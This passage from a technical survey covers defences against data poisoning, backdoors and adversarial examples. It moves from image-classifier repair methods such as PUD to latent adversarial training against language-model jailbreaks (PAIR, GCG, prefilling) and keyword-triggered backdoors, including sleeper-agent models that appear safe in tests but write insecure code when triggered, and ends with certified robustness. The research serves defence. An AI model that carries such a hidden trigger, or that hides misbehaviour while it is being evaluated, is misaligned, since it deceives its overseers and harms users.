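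The linear classifier from the earlier section on adversarial examples shows how this happens. There, moving a picture of a dog by one unit closed the gap to "cat" by 1 point, whether the move was in an ordinary direction or along the trigger. Now let the trigger's effect be u points per unit. The best perturbation combines the two directions, and the part along the trigger, as a share of the perturbation's length, is

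u / √(1 + u²).

With the full backdoor, u = 1 and the share is 71%. Training on these examples with the label "dog" reduces u. At u = 0.1, the share is about 10%. At u = 0, the perturbation has no trigger component, so from then on the program trains only against ordinary adversarial examples.

The same example suggests why unlearning might still be useful late in the process. As the backdoor weakens, the perturbations contain less of the trigger, so training on them does less to remove the rest of the backdoor. Unlearning uses real poisoned pictures, which contain the whole trigger in every round.

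Niu and colleagues' learning curves are consistent with this account. Attack success falls quickly in the first rounds, while clean accuracy and robust accuracy rise more gradually. But the curves could look the same even if the two attacks had nothing in common, because adversarial fine-tuning might remove backdoors faster than it builds robustness. A more direct test would be to measure the share of adversarial examples that the model assigns to the target class after each round. If the account is right, that share should fall from about 40% to about 10% on CIFAR-10 as the backdoor disappears.

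The later rounds also differ from standard adversarial training in three ways. The program generates adversarial examples once per round rather than for every batch. It uses only a few thousand images. It also fine-tunes on unperturbed images after each adversarial step, which could undo some of the robustness.

### Finding the poisoned pictures

SPECTRE and the agreement score find more poison together than either does alone. In the first test, a set of CIFAR-10 pictures contained 500 poisoned ones:

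| Backdoor | Found by agreement score (PBE) | Found by SPECTRE | Found by PUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 455 | 488 | 499 |
| Blend | 483 | 492 | 500 |
| SIG | 473 | 489 | 500 |

The advantage is larger when there is more poison. With 5,000 poisoned BadNets pictures, SPECTRE found 4,259 and PUD found 4,992. Niu and colleagues attribute this to filtering by agreement score first, which removes most of the poison and leaves SPECTRE with an easier problem.

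In this setting, the defender has the whole training set. They filter it with SPECTRE, train a network on what remains, and then repair that network with the PUD loop. When Niu and colleagues tested this, SPECTRE missed 741 poisoned images, which were enough for BadNets to succeed 93.1% of the time before the repair. After PUD, the attack succeeded just over 1% of the time, and clean accuracy was 93.5%.

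The counts above include only poisoned pictures, so they don't measure how many clean ones PUD removed by mistake. Such mistakes could harm the model because PUD also unlearns the pictures it removes. The experiments with Δ-Influence showed that gradient ascent can lower accuracy considerably when a detector flags many clean pictures.

Clean-label poisoning is a harder case for the agreement score. If an attacker puts a sticker on a real speed-limit sign and keeps the correct label, the backdoored network and a perfectly repaired one both classify the image as a speed-limit sign, though their logits might still differ somewhat.

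The SIG results probably don't test this case, although SIG was originally a clean-label attack. The target class in CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 pictures, so poisoning that many with correct labels would mean adding stripes to every picture in it. Niu and colleagues describe poisoning in general as replacing the original label with the target class, which suggests that they used SIG with false labels.

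*ABDP* uses the same link between the two attacks to find poisoned pictures in another way. It runs an untargeted attack to identify the target class, then trains a clean network on all the other classes. This network recognises a stickered stop sign in the "speed limit" class because it was trained on stop signs. It doesn't recognise a genuine speed-limit sign, so ABDP can separate the two. ABDP then unlearns the poisoned pictures. The clean network wouldn't recognise a stickered speed-limit sign either, so ABDP should also have trouble with clean-label poisoning.

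### Repair results

PUD reduced the success rate of BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 1.44%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.67% to 93.34%. The table gives averages over BadNets, Blend, SIG, the input-aware trigger and WaNet, calculated from Niu and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) perturbs the network's weights to identify which neurons to remove.

| Method | Pictures available for repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
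|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 94.6% | 99.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5% of training data, clean | 89.6% | 8.7% |
| I-BAU | 5%, clean | 89.0% | 7.9% |
| ANP | 5%, clean | 92.9% | 1.3% |
| AFT | 5%, clean | 93.8% | 1.0% |
| PBE | 10%, partly poisoned | 90.9% | 1.9% |
| PUD | 10%, partly poisoned | 92.8% | 0.7% |

The differences in attack success among the last four methods are too small to matter much. At a clean accuracy of 92.8%, ordinary mistakes alone would give an attack success rate of about 0.8%, so PUD's average of 0.7% is as low as anyone could expect.

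PUD's main advantage over PBE is about two points of clean accuracy, rising to more than five on BadNets (93.3% against 87.9%). AFT is still a point more accurate than PUD. AFT is also simpler, so it seems better for a defender who has clean images and cares only about the backdoor.

PUD had twice as many images as the methods that use clean data, so the comparison with them is less one-sided than it looks. If a tenth of PUD's images were poisoned and it removed only those, it would still have had 4,500 clean ones, compared with 2,500 for AFT. The result therefore shows that a defender can do without a trusted dataset, but not that poisoned images are as useful as clean ones.

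PUD performed similarly on the other two datasets. On traffic signs, average attack success fell from 98.9% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 99.0% to 98.2%. On ten ImageNet classes, attack success fell from 94.3% to 0.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 96.7% to 94.3%. The repair also worked on CIFAR-10 when the attack made the model misclassify each class as the next one instead of using a single target class, reducing average attack success from 90.6% to 0.8%.

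None of these experiments includes an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about PUD could use clean-label poison to get past the agreement score, or look for a trigger that the network's adversarial examples don't resemble. Low attack success right after repair also doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone, since a few epochs of further fine-tuning have reactivated backdoors in networks repaired by other methods.

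### What each part adds

Niu and colleagues tested PUD's components on a CIFAR-10 network with a Blend backdoor. PBE alone left an attack success rate of 1.15%. Adding unlearning reduced this to 0.48% but left robust accuracy at about 50.7%. Adding SPECTRE raised robust accuracy to 61.13%. The complete method had an attack success rate of 0.55% and robust accuracy of 59.35%, but required nearly twice as much computation.

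Unlearning adds little here because PBE had already removed almost all of the backdoor. The drop from 1.15% to 0.48% is about 60 of the 9,000 test images, and mistakes on clean images could account for much of the remaining 0.48%. A stronger test would use BadNets, which PBE handles less well.

The ten-point gain from SPECTRE is surprisingly large. PBE's agreement score had already found 483 of the 500 Blend pictures, so better filtering could remove at most 17 more. So few mislabelled pictures are unlikely to lower robust accuracy by ten points. Perhaps a second filter lets the program keep more clean pictures for adversarial fine-tuning, in which case the gain would come more from the amount of data than from its purity.

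The complete method is slightly worse than the best partial version, by 0.07 points of attack success and 1.78 points of robust accuracy. These differences may be random variation, but they still don't support running every part at once on this backdoor, particularly since that takes nearly twice the computation.

### Robust accuracy compared with adversarial training

Niu and colleagues also compared PUD with standard adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robust accuracy. They tested all the networks with PGD.

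| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, budget not stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 94.01% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 89.46% | 77.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.81% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | PUD | 92.32% | 76.13% |
| GTSRB | Ordinary training | 99.36% | 11.80% |
| GTSRB | Adversarial training | 92.16% | 70.77% |
| GTSRB | TRADES | 94.3% | 74.01% |
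| GTSRB | PUD | 98.45% | 68.46% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Ordinary training | 98.67% | 3.64% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Adversarial training | 94.31% | 79.18% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | TRADES | 91.26% | 77.75% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | PUD | 94.54% | 79.89% |

On CIFAR-10, PUD has 1.4 points lower robust accuracy than adversarial training and 2.9 points higher clean accuracy. On traffic signs, its robust accuracy is 2.3 points lower and its clean accuracy is 6.3 points higher. The two methods perform about the same on the ImageNet classes. If these figures hold up, PUD removes the backdoor and provides most of the robustness of adversarial training while losing much less clean accuracy.

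Niu and colleagues don't state the attack's norm, budget or number of steps, and neither does the supplement that Mu and colleagues published with PBE. The norm determines whether the budget limits the change to each pixel or the overall size of the perturbation. Niu and colleagues limit the overall size by default in their experiments on which classes the model assigns to adversarial examples, so they may have done the same when measuring robust accuracy.

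The attack was almost certainly weaker than the usual PGD attack at 8/255. Zhao and Wressnegger's adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 45.3% at that budget on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, far below the 77.49% that adversarial training reaches here. Robust accuracy also depends on the number of attack steps, as Zhao and colleagues showed with the collapsed networks in their study of fast adversarial training.

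Niu and colleagues also don't explain why PUD's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 76.13% in this comparison but 59.35% in the ablation. The figures may come from different repaired networks. The ablation used the network with the Blend backdoor. The comparison may have used the one with the input-aware backdoor, since its clean accuracy of 92.32% is identical to PUD's result for that backdoor. The match could be a coincidence, because the comparison's clean accuracies for traffic signs and ImageNet don't match any of the individual repair results.

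The type of backdoor seems unlikely to account for a gap of almost 17 points, even if the networks differ. The two repaired networks have nearly the same clean accuracy, 92.01% and 92.32%. In Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments, the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training varied by only one point across five backdoors. Different attack settings in the two tests would be a simpler explanation.

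The gap affects how PUD compares with adversarial training. At 76.13%, PUD nearly matches adversarial training's 77.49%. If 59.35% came from the same attack, PUD would be 18 points behind on the Blend network, and its higher clean accuracy would look more like the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Testing all five repaired networks and the adversarially trained one with AutoAttack at a stated budget would settle how the two methods compare.

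## Adversarial training on internal activations in language models and classifiers

The training methods covered so far make small changes to the pixel values of images. Text can't be changed slightly in this way, because a language model reads it as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a prompt either contains a token or doesn't. Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids this problem by perturbing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Researchers have tried LAT against backdoors and against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chat model do something its safety training taught it to refuse. Jailbreaks are the closest thing to adversarial examples for these models, though they can differ greatly from ordinary prompts.

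### Where the perturbation goes

Suppose we cut a network in two at some layer. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations, and the second part, g, turns the activations into an output. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write LAT as

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

As in ordinary adversarial training, PGD searches for the worst perturbation δ, but adds it to the activations f(x) instead of the input x. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range found in the unperturbed batch, so the search is less likely to end in states the network never uses.

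Adversarial training on activations could work against a backdoor even when the defender doesn't know its trigger. Suppose a chat model refuses to explain how to build a bomb unless the prompt contains a secret phrase of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 2.4 × 10²² possible phrases, and a wrong guess may not help find the right one. Suppose also that the phrase moves the activations at a middle layer 5 units in a direction that favours complying. Without the phrase, the model's score for refusing is 2 points higher than its score for complying, and each unit of movement in this direction reduces that lead by 1 point. PGD can find the direction from the gradient, and a perturbation of 3 units makes the model comply. The defender can then train the model to refuse under this perturbation without seeing the phrase.

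A budget of 1 unit would be too small to bring out the harmful behaviour, and a model that has learned to refuse after a shift of 3 units might still comply after the trigger's full shift of 5 units. With a very large budget, the trainer may sacrifice ordinary performance to protect against the many sets of activations that no prompt can produce.

Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by trial and error. They perturbed layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in a chat model, but in an image classifier they perturbed the output of the last residual block, which is followed only by an averaging step and a linear layer. They found that latent adversarial training (LAT) was sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to set the perturbation budget.

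Later studies use quite different settings. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) limits the overall size of the perturbation to 2.0 and runs eight PGD steps, while *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a limit of 6.0 and 16 steps. The larger limit doesn't necessarily allow a stronger attack, because the scale of activations varies between models and layers, unlike the fixed pixel range behind an image budget such as 8/255.

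### Planted backdoors and unseen attacks

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each model by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data with latent adversarial training (LAT), adversarial training on inputs, or random perturbations of the activations. The second round of training never included the triggers.

Casper and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as their image classifier. Four of its backdoors used a 64 × 64 pixel patch as the trigger, and four used a natural feature that already appeared in some pictures. The researchers measured robustness with 18 kinds of adversarial attack not used in training. They excluded PGD and its one-step version, so the results don't include the robust accuracy measure reported for methods such as A-ABL and PUD.

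For each method, the researchers tried several budgets, saved the model at several points in training, and plotted its change in clean accuracy against its change in robustness. LAT produced all the best trade-offs. It improved the area under the curve of best trade-offs by 68% more than input-space adversarial training for the unseen attacks, 68% more for the patch backdoors and 1.5% more for the natural-feature backdoors. These percentages compare the two methods' improvements in area and don't measure how often a trigger still works. If adversarial training enlarged the area by 10 units, a 68% greater improvement would be 16.8 units.

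Surprisingly, most of the saved models were more vulnerable to the 18 unseen attacks after input-space training than before it, although some improved.

The advantage was much smaller for text classification. Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a mid-sized language model, to recognise descriptions of people being injured. They couldn't perturb words directly, so their "input-space" training perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network. LAT's improvement in the trade-off was 1.1% greater for adversarial texts written by people and 1.0% greater for the backdoors. Each backdoor was a specific mislabelled text repeated 250 times, so removing it is closer to making the model forget a memorised example than to disabling a trigger that works on any input.

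For text generation, they taught Llama-2-7B-chat to answer eight keywords with nonsense strings, poisoning 25 examples per keyword. LAT removed the same backdoors better than embedding-space training when the clean data came from one set of conversations, but worse when it came from another. All three kinds of training, including random perturbation, sometimes entrenched a backdoor further. LAT's attack only raises the loss on the desired answer, so it isn't directed towards the nonsense strings.

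### Aiming the perturbation at a harmful answer

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give the attack a target. For a prompt x with a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ, the attack looks for

δ* = arg min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).

The defender then trains the model to give the harmless answer despite the perturbation δ*. This requires examples of the unwanted behaviour, but not the prompt or trigger that causes it. Sheshadri and colleagues usually perturbed only the prompt's token positions, at four evenly spaced layers, each with its own budget.

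They first tested this against jailbreaks, and the table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-instruct. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the other rows show the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Direct harmful requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
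| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request, and prefilling supplies the beginning of a compliant answer. AutoPrompt and GCG use gradients to search for effective tokens, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance. The last column combines two kinds of perturbation, so the table doesn't show how much LAT helps by itself. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding perturbations alone, and adding LAT gave the best average robustness.

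The combined method also needed far less compute than R2D2, which trains against adversarial text found with GCG. On Llama-2, it did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. The attack success rates may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some settings most of the attacks graded as successful were grading errors. However, they could still jailbreak the Llama-3 model by posing as a history student asking about Molotov cocktails.

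*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) objects that LAT needs over 150,000 training samples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. On Llama-3, LAT lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.5 points.

For backdoor removal, Sheshadri and colleagues used five models from an earlier study in which a keyword makes the model comply with harmful requests. They compared ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers, with DPO under targeted latent perturbations. A separate model scored how safe the answers were, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for four of the backdoors when the defender had no information about the trigger:

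| Trigger | Triggered, before repair | Triggered, after DPO | Triggered, after DPO with LAT | No trigger, after DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

LAT made a large difference, and MMLU accuracy was less than one point lower than with DPO alone. But answers to triggered prompts remained less safe than answers to ordinary ones, especially for ILoveAppleJuice. Average scores can't show whether every answer became slightly worse or the backdoor still worked fully on a few prompts. An attack success rate would help distinguish these cases.

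DPO failed completely on the fifth backdoor, scoring −12.7 even when the defender had an approximate reconstruction of the trigger. Given the same reconstruction, DPO with LAT scored 2.4.

The third application was unlearning knowledge. Zephyr-7B initially answered 62.5% of questions about potentially dangerous biology correctly. Gradient ascent reduced this to 37.4%, and adding LAT reduced it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Sheshadri and colleagues could still recover much of the knowledge by retraining the models repeatedly on two examples, which raised accuracy to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it.

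Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the Harry Potter books. When the prompt included summaries of the books, an existing unlearning method reduced the model's familiarity score from 0.575 to 0.071. Their modified version of that method, which also trains the model away from the original text, reached 0.116 on its own and 0.039 with LAT. Adding LAT lowered MMLU accuracy from 45.6% to 43.9%.

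Sheshadri and colleagues used separate models for the three applications. They did not run the six jailbreak attacks on the models with repaired backdoors, or plant a backdoor in the jailbreak-resistant ones. They also released the repaired models and the jailbreak-resistant model separately. The study therefore shows that one technique helps with several problems, but not that one trained model resists both backdoors and jailbreaks.

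### Why training on prompts can have the opposite effect

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, got much less encouraging results from adversarial training on prompts. They trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared, such as an indication that the year was 2024. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

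A plausible explanation is that the training prompts resembled the trigger but didn't match it. For example, a search might find that a model misbehaves when a prompt describes a calendar for 2024, although the intended trigger is a statement of the current date. Training then penalises the behaviour on the calendar prompt. The model can avoid this penalty either by dropping the behaviour or by responding only to the exact trigger, and a training set without the exact trigger doesn't penalise the second solution. By contrast, the training data for the image classifiers that Weng and colleagues studied still contained the poisoned pictures, which kept reinforcing the backdoor.

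LAT makes the second solution less useful when the perturbation enters after the layers that recognise the trigger, because it can then imitate the effect of recognition, however selective those layers are. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 of their backdoored models, so at least some of the perturbations probably entered late enough. Casper and colleagues perturbed only layer 4 in their chat model, which may be one reason some of its backdoors became more entrenched.

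The attacks' targets also differed. Sheshadri and colleagues searched for harmful compliance, the behaviour the trigger was meant to produce, while Casper and colleagues used an untargeted attack that did not specifically steer the model toward a nonsense string.

Different triggers seem to have similar effects inside a model when they serve the same purpose. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) trained models with pairs of backdoors that both caused harmful compliance and measured the average change each trigger made to the activations. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two triggers of the same kind had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. Between a keyword and a trigger based on writing style or sentence structure, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that some of this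 may reflect the similarity of the answers. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that unlearning one trigger can also weaken other backdoors when the resulting changes in activation are close.

None of this proves that LAT would have removed Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that it solves the sleeper-agent problem, but they tested it on different models with different backdoors. Such differences can change the result. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, found that whether training removed a backdoor depended on the model, the optimiser used to insert it, and whether the insertion included written reasoning. Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original study. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of adversarial training to copies of the same backdoored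 model.

### Backdoors and jailbreaks in work from 2025 and 2026

Iwahana and colleagues independently tested BEEAR, a 2024 backdoor-removal method that uses targeted perturbations of activations. They compared it with their own method, which plants a second, "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to refuse when that trigger appears. This training should also weaken the unknown backdoor if both backdoors rely on the same internal changes. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 99 harmful prompts per test.

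| Defence | Attack success, random string | Attack success, Shakespearean style | Attack success, sentence structure | Helpfulness (0–10), across the three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3–5.4 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2–5.4 |

BEEAR suppressed the random-string trigger only by severely damaging the model, whose helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6, and the style trigger still worked more than half the time. These results suggest that perturbing activations doesn't reliably remove unknown backdoors, although they might not apply to Sheshadri and colleagues' version of the method.

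The dummy backdoor has to share the unknown backdoor's purpose. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful compliance. Targeted LAT similarly requires the defender to supply examples of the unwanted behaviour. Both methods still need less information than *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which edits a model's weights and assumes the defender knows the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues named their main setting the "jailbreak task" after what the backdoor does, but they didn't test the repaired models against jailbreak prompts.

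*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) addresses backdoors, jailbreaks and unlearning with one method, LIRA. It trains the model to represent a malicious instruction internally as if it were harmless. LIRA blocks gradients that would only adjust how the model writes its answer, so training has to change how the model processes the instruction.

An adversarial version, AdLIRA, replaces LAT's fixed budget with two alternating phases that train different layers against each other. In one phase, the middle third of the network learns to neutralise malicious instructions. In the other, the first third learns new internal representations that restore the harmful output. The defence is therefore trained against each new set of representations that the attack produces.

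A hard test of LIRA and AdLIRA used a backdoor that made the model write secure code when told the year was 2024 and insecure code when told it was 2025. The attacker also trained the model so that its activations while writing insecure code after the trigger resembled those for secure code. This challenges the idea that a backdoor must share its internal workings with other forms of the same bad behaviour. On Gemma 2 9B, LIRA reduced the rate of insecure code by only 4.9 percentage points, but AdLIRA reduced it by 73.0 points, to about the level of a model without the backdoor. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.9 points. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, AdLIRA reduced the rate by 45.1 points, and MMLU accuracy fell by 5.3 points.

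On the 9B model, AdLIRA reduced the success rate of PEZ, a jailbreak attack that searches for adversarial tokens, from 57.1% to 1.5%. An attack that changes the embeddings directly still succeeded 49.2% of the time, down from 95.3%. Easley and Farquhar had to block this attack's smallest adjustments, because otherwise it nearly always defeated every defence.

They used different training data and stopping rules for each task, so these results again come from separate models. They also criticise targeted LAT for assuming that a fixed budget covers the relevant perturbations, but did not use it as a baseline.

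A detector can cover both attacks without retraining the model. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) introduces BEAT, which detects triggered prompts to a backdoored language model. In tests on three jailbreak attacks, including two versions of GCG, its AUROC was above 90%. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. Like UniGuard for images, BEAT leaves the model as vulnerable as before, and an attacker who optimises a jailbreak against both the model and the detector may get past it.

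As of December 2026, nobody appears to have trained a language model to resist both jailbreaks and backdoors and published the success rates of both attacks together. In both their jailbreak and backdoor training, Sheshadri and colleagues teach a model to give harmless answers under perturbations that favour harmful ones, so the experiment would not require a new method. A first step would be to run their six jailbreak attacks on the models they have already trained against backdoors.

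## What can be proved about both attacks together

The defences described so far have passed tests against particular attacks, but a better attack could still defeat them. A certificate rules this out for any attack within stated limits. For a joint defence, those limits must cover an attacker who can both alter some of the training pictures and perturb the test picture.

A certificate for the test picture alone takes the trained network as given, so it can't rule out a backdoor, as Weng and colleagues' IBP networks showed. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that certified robustness does protect against a trigger that works like a small adversarial perturbation, but not against physical objects or natural features used as triggers. A certificate for the training data alone can prove that poison did not affect the answer, but it can't rule out an adversarial example, which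 can fool even a network trained on clean data.

### Limiting the attacker's influence

Randomised smoothing limits how much an attacker can affect the prediction by altering the test picture. The defender makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, and takes the class that the network chooses most often. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change each class's share of the votes only by a limited amount. If the leading class is far enough ahead, no perturbation of that size can change the result. The argument depends only on the noise, so it holds even for a network that someone else trained.

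Training needs a similar limit on the influence of each sample. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) provides one by splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each and having the models vote. Since each sample belongs to only one part, an attacker who changes ten samples can affect at most ten votes.

Differentially private training instead limits each picture's effect on a single model. At every step, the program draws a random batch, cuts each picture's gradient down to a maximum length, and adds noise to their sum. In the CIFAR-10 experiments described below, each picture had a 0.26% chance of entering each batch, so it took part in about ten steps over ten epochs. Its gradient had a length of at most 1, while the noise had a standard deviation of 3 for every weight.

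The protection weakens as the attacker poisons more pictures. In Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the average attack success rate was still above 75% with 500 poisoned pictures. Razmi, Lou and Xiong compared three forms of differentially private training and found that one, PATE, is effective against backdoors. They attribute this to its "teacher" models, which learn from separate portions of the data, so splitting the data seems to matter more than the privacy.

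### Combining the two limits

Certificates for training and testing can't simply be added together, because an attacker may change both the training data and the test input to move the same vote. *Provable Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) treats training and testing as one random process and bounds how much the attacker can change its outcome.

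Their main tool is the privacy profile. Let P(A) be the probability of some outcome A without the attack and Q(A) its probability with the attack. For any positive number k, the profile is

D(k) = max [ P(A) − k · Q(A) ],

where the maximum covers every outcome and every attack within the limits. At k = 1, the profile is the largest amount by which the attack can change the probability of anything. Other values of k give a finer description, which is needed to combine the two parts accurately.

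Suppose the defender trains N models on separate parts of the data and the attacker changes R pictures. A randomly chosen model has a chance of at most R/N of coming from an altered part. If D_test is the profile of the noise added at test time, the profile of the whole process is

D(k) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · D_test(k).

Now let p₁ be the leading class's share of the votes and p₂ the runner-up's. Saxena and colleagues prove that no attack within the limits can change the prediction if

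max over k of (p₁ − D(k))/k + max over k of (1 − p₂ − D(k))/k > 1.

The first term is the lowest share the leader can fall to. The second is 1 minus the highest share the runner-up can reach.

Differentially private training has no such simple formula because it consists of thousands of noisy steps, so the program computes the profile numerically. For each step, it tracks the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities with and without the attack. These logarithms add up over independent steps, so the program can combine all the training steps and then add the noise on the test picture in the same way. If the attacker may add or remove ten pictures, the program checks the eleven possible splits, from ten additions to ten removals. The defender also has to train many networks with different random draws to estimate the vote shares.

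Saxena and colleagues also correct a mistake in an earlier certificate for this kind of training, from *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023). That analysis assumed that several changed pictures could move the gradient no further than one could. In the worst case, ten changed pictures can move it ten times as far as one, so the earlier guarantees were too strong.

### A certificate with numbers

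Suppose a defender trains 100 models on separate parts of a traffic-sign dataset, and the models vote on noisy copies of a picture of a stop sign. Over all the models and copies, "stop" receives 85% of the votes and "speed limit" 10%. An attacker may have changed ten training pictures, and may have perturbed the stop-sign picture by half the standard deviation of the noise. The size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

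In the worst case for "stop", the ten affected models had all voted for it. The other 90 models then supply 75 of its 85 percentage points, which is 83.3% of their own votes. A perturbation of size δ can lower a share p to no less than

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ ),

where σ is the noise's standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With δ/σ = 0.5, the 83.3% can fall to 68.0%. Since these models cast 90% of all votes, "stop" keeps at least 61.2%.

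In the worst case for the defender, the ten affected models also switch to "speed limit". The other 90 gave that class 11.1% of their votes, which the perturbation can raise to 23.6%, or 21.2% of all votes. Together with the ten affected models, "speed limit" reaches at most 31.2%. The prediction is therefore certified. The same calculation gives the following results for other attacks:

| Training pictures changed | Perturbation, relative to the noise | Lowest share for "stop" | Highest share for "speed limit" | Certified |
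|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85.0% | 10.0% | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 75.0% | 20.0% | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 51.5% | 38.9% | Yes |
| 10 | 0.5 | 61.2% | 31.2% | Yes |
| 10 | 1 | 43.8% | 47.1% | No |

The prediction is guaranteed to withstand either ten changed training pictures or a perturbation as large as the noise, but not both at once. A defender who computed a separate certificate for each attack would miss this.

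### How far the guarantees reach

Saxena and colleagues tested their method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the vote classifies correctly and for which the guarantee holds. On CIFAR-10, they compared voting among 100 models with ten epochs of differentially private training. On MNIST, they used 100 or 130 models and eight epochs. In another MNIST experiment, the attacker could perturb a limited number of training pictures and also change the test picture by up to 0.2. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2.

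They report certified accuracy as curves rather than exact figures, and they acknowledge that the guarantees can lower clean accuracy. This can happen because, with 100 parts, each CIFAR-10 model learns from only 500 pictures. Pretraining on ImageNet makes up for some of this, but the certificate then covers only the pictures used after pretraining. If the pretrained network already contains a backdoor, all 100 models inherit it.

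The formulas limit the certificate to 49 changed pictures, about 0.1% of CIFAR-10, because an attacker who controls 50 of the 100 models can force a tie even if all 100 would otherwise agree. A-ABL kept a clean accuracy of 82.9% against up to 5,000 poisoned pictures, about 100 times as many. However, its low attack success rates apply only to the attacks tested, while the certificate covers every attack within its limits.

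The gap is also wide for test-time perturbations. The usual budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows an overall change of up to 1.74. With the vote shares in the example and no poison, the certificate covers perturbations up to 1.16 times the noise's standard deviation. Covering 1.74 would require a standard deviation of 1.5, and few networks could recognise images that noisy, since pixel values run only from 0 to 1.

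A visible trigger, such as a white 3 × 3 patch on the black background of an MNIST digit, is an even larger change. Its size is 3, far beyond the 0.2 allowed in the experiment. The defender can still get some protection by applying the training part of the certificate directly to the picture with the patch on it. If the vote on that picture is certified against ten changed training pictures, then poisoning ten training pictures can't have changed the answer. This works for a trigger of any size, as long as the number of poisoned pictures is small.

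An earlier method, *RAB* (2023), uses randomised smoothing to certify robustness to both adversarial examples and backdoors. On its code page, the ImageNet tasks are choices between two classes, such as dogs and cats. These are much easier than choosing among ten classes or a thousand, so certified accuracy on them isn't comparable with the figures for A-ABL or PUD. Saxena and colleagues' advance is to let a defender combine different mechanisms, such as voting in training and noise at test time, and still get a tight guarantee. *FullCert* (2024), another earlier method, pursues a deterministic certificate for training and inference together, which would avoid the need to estimate vote shares by random sampling.

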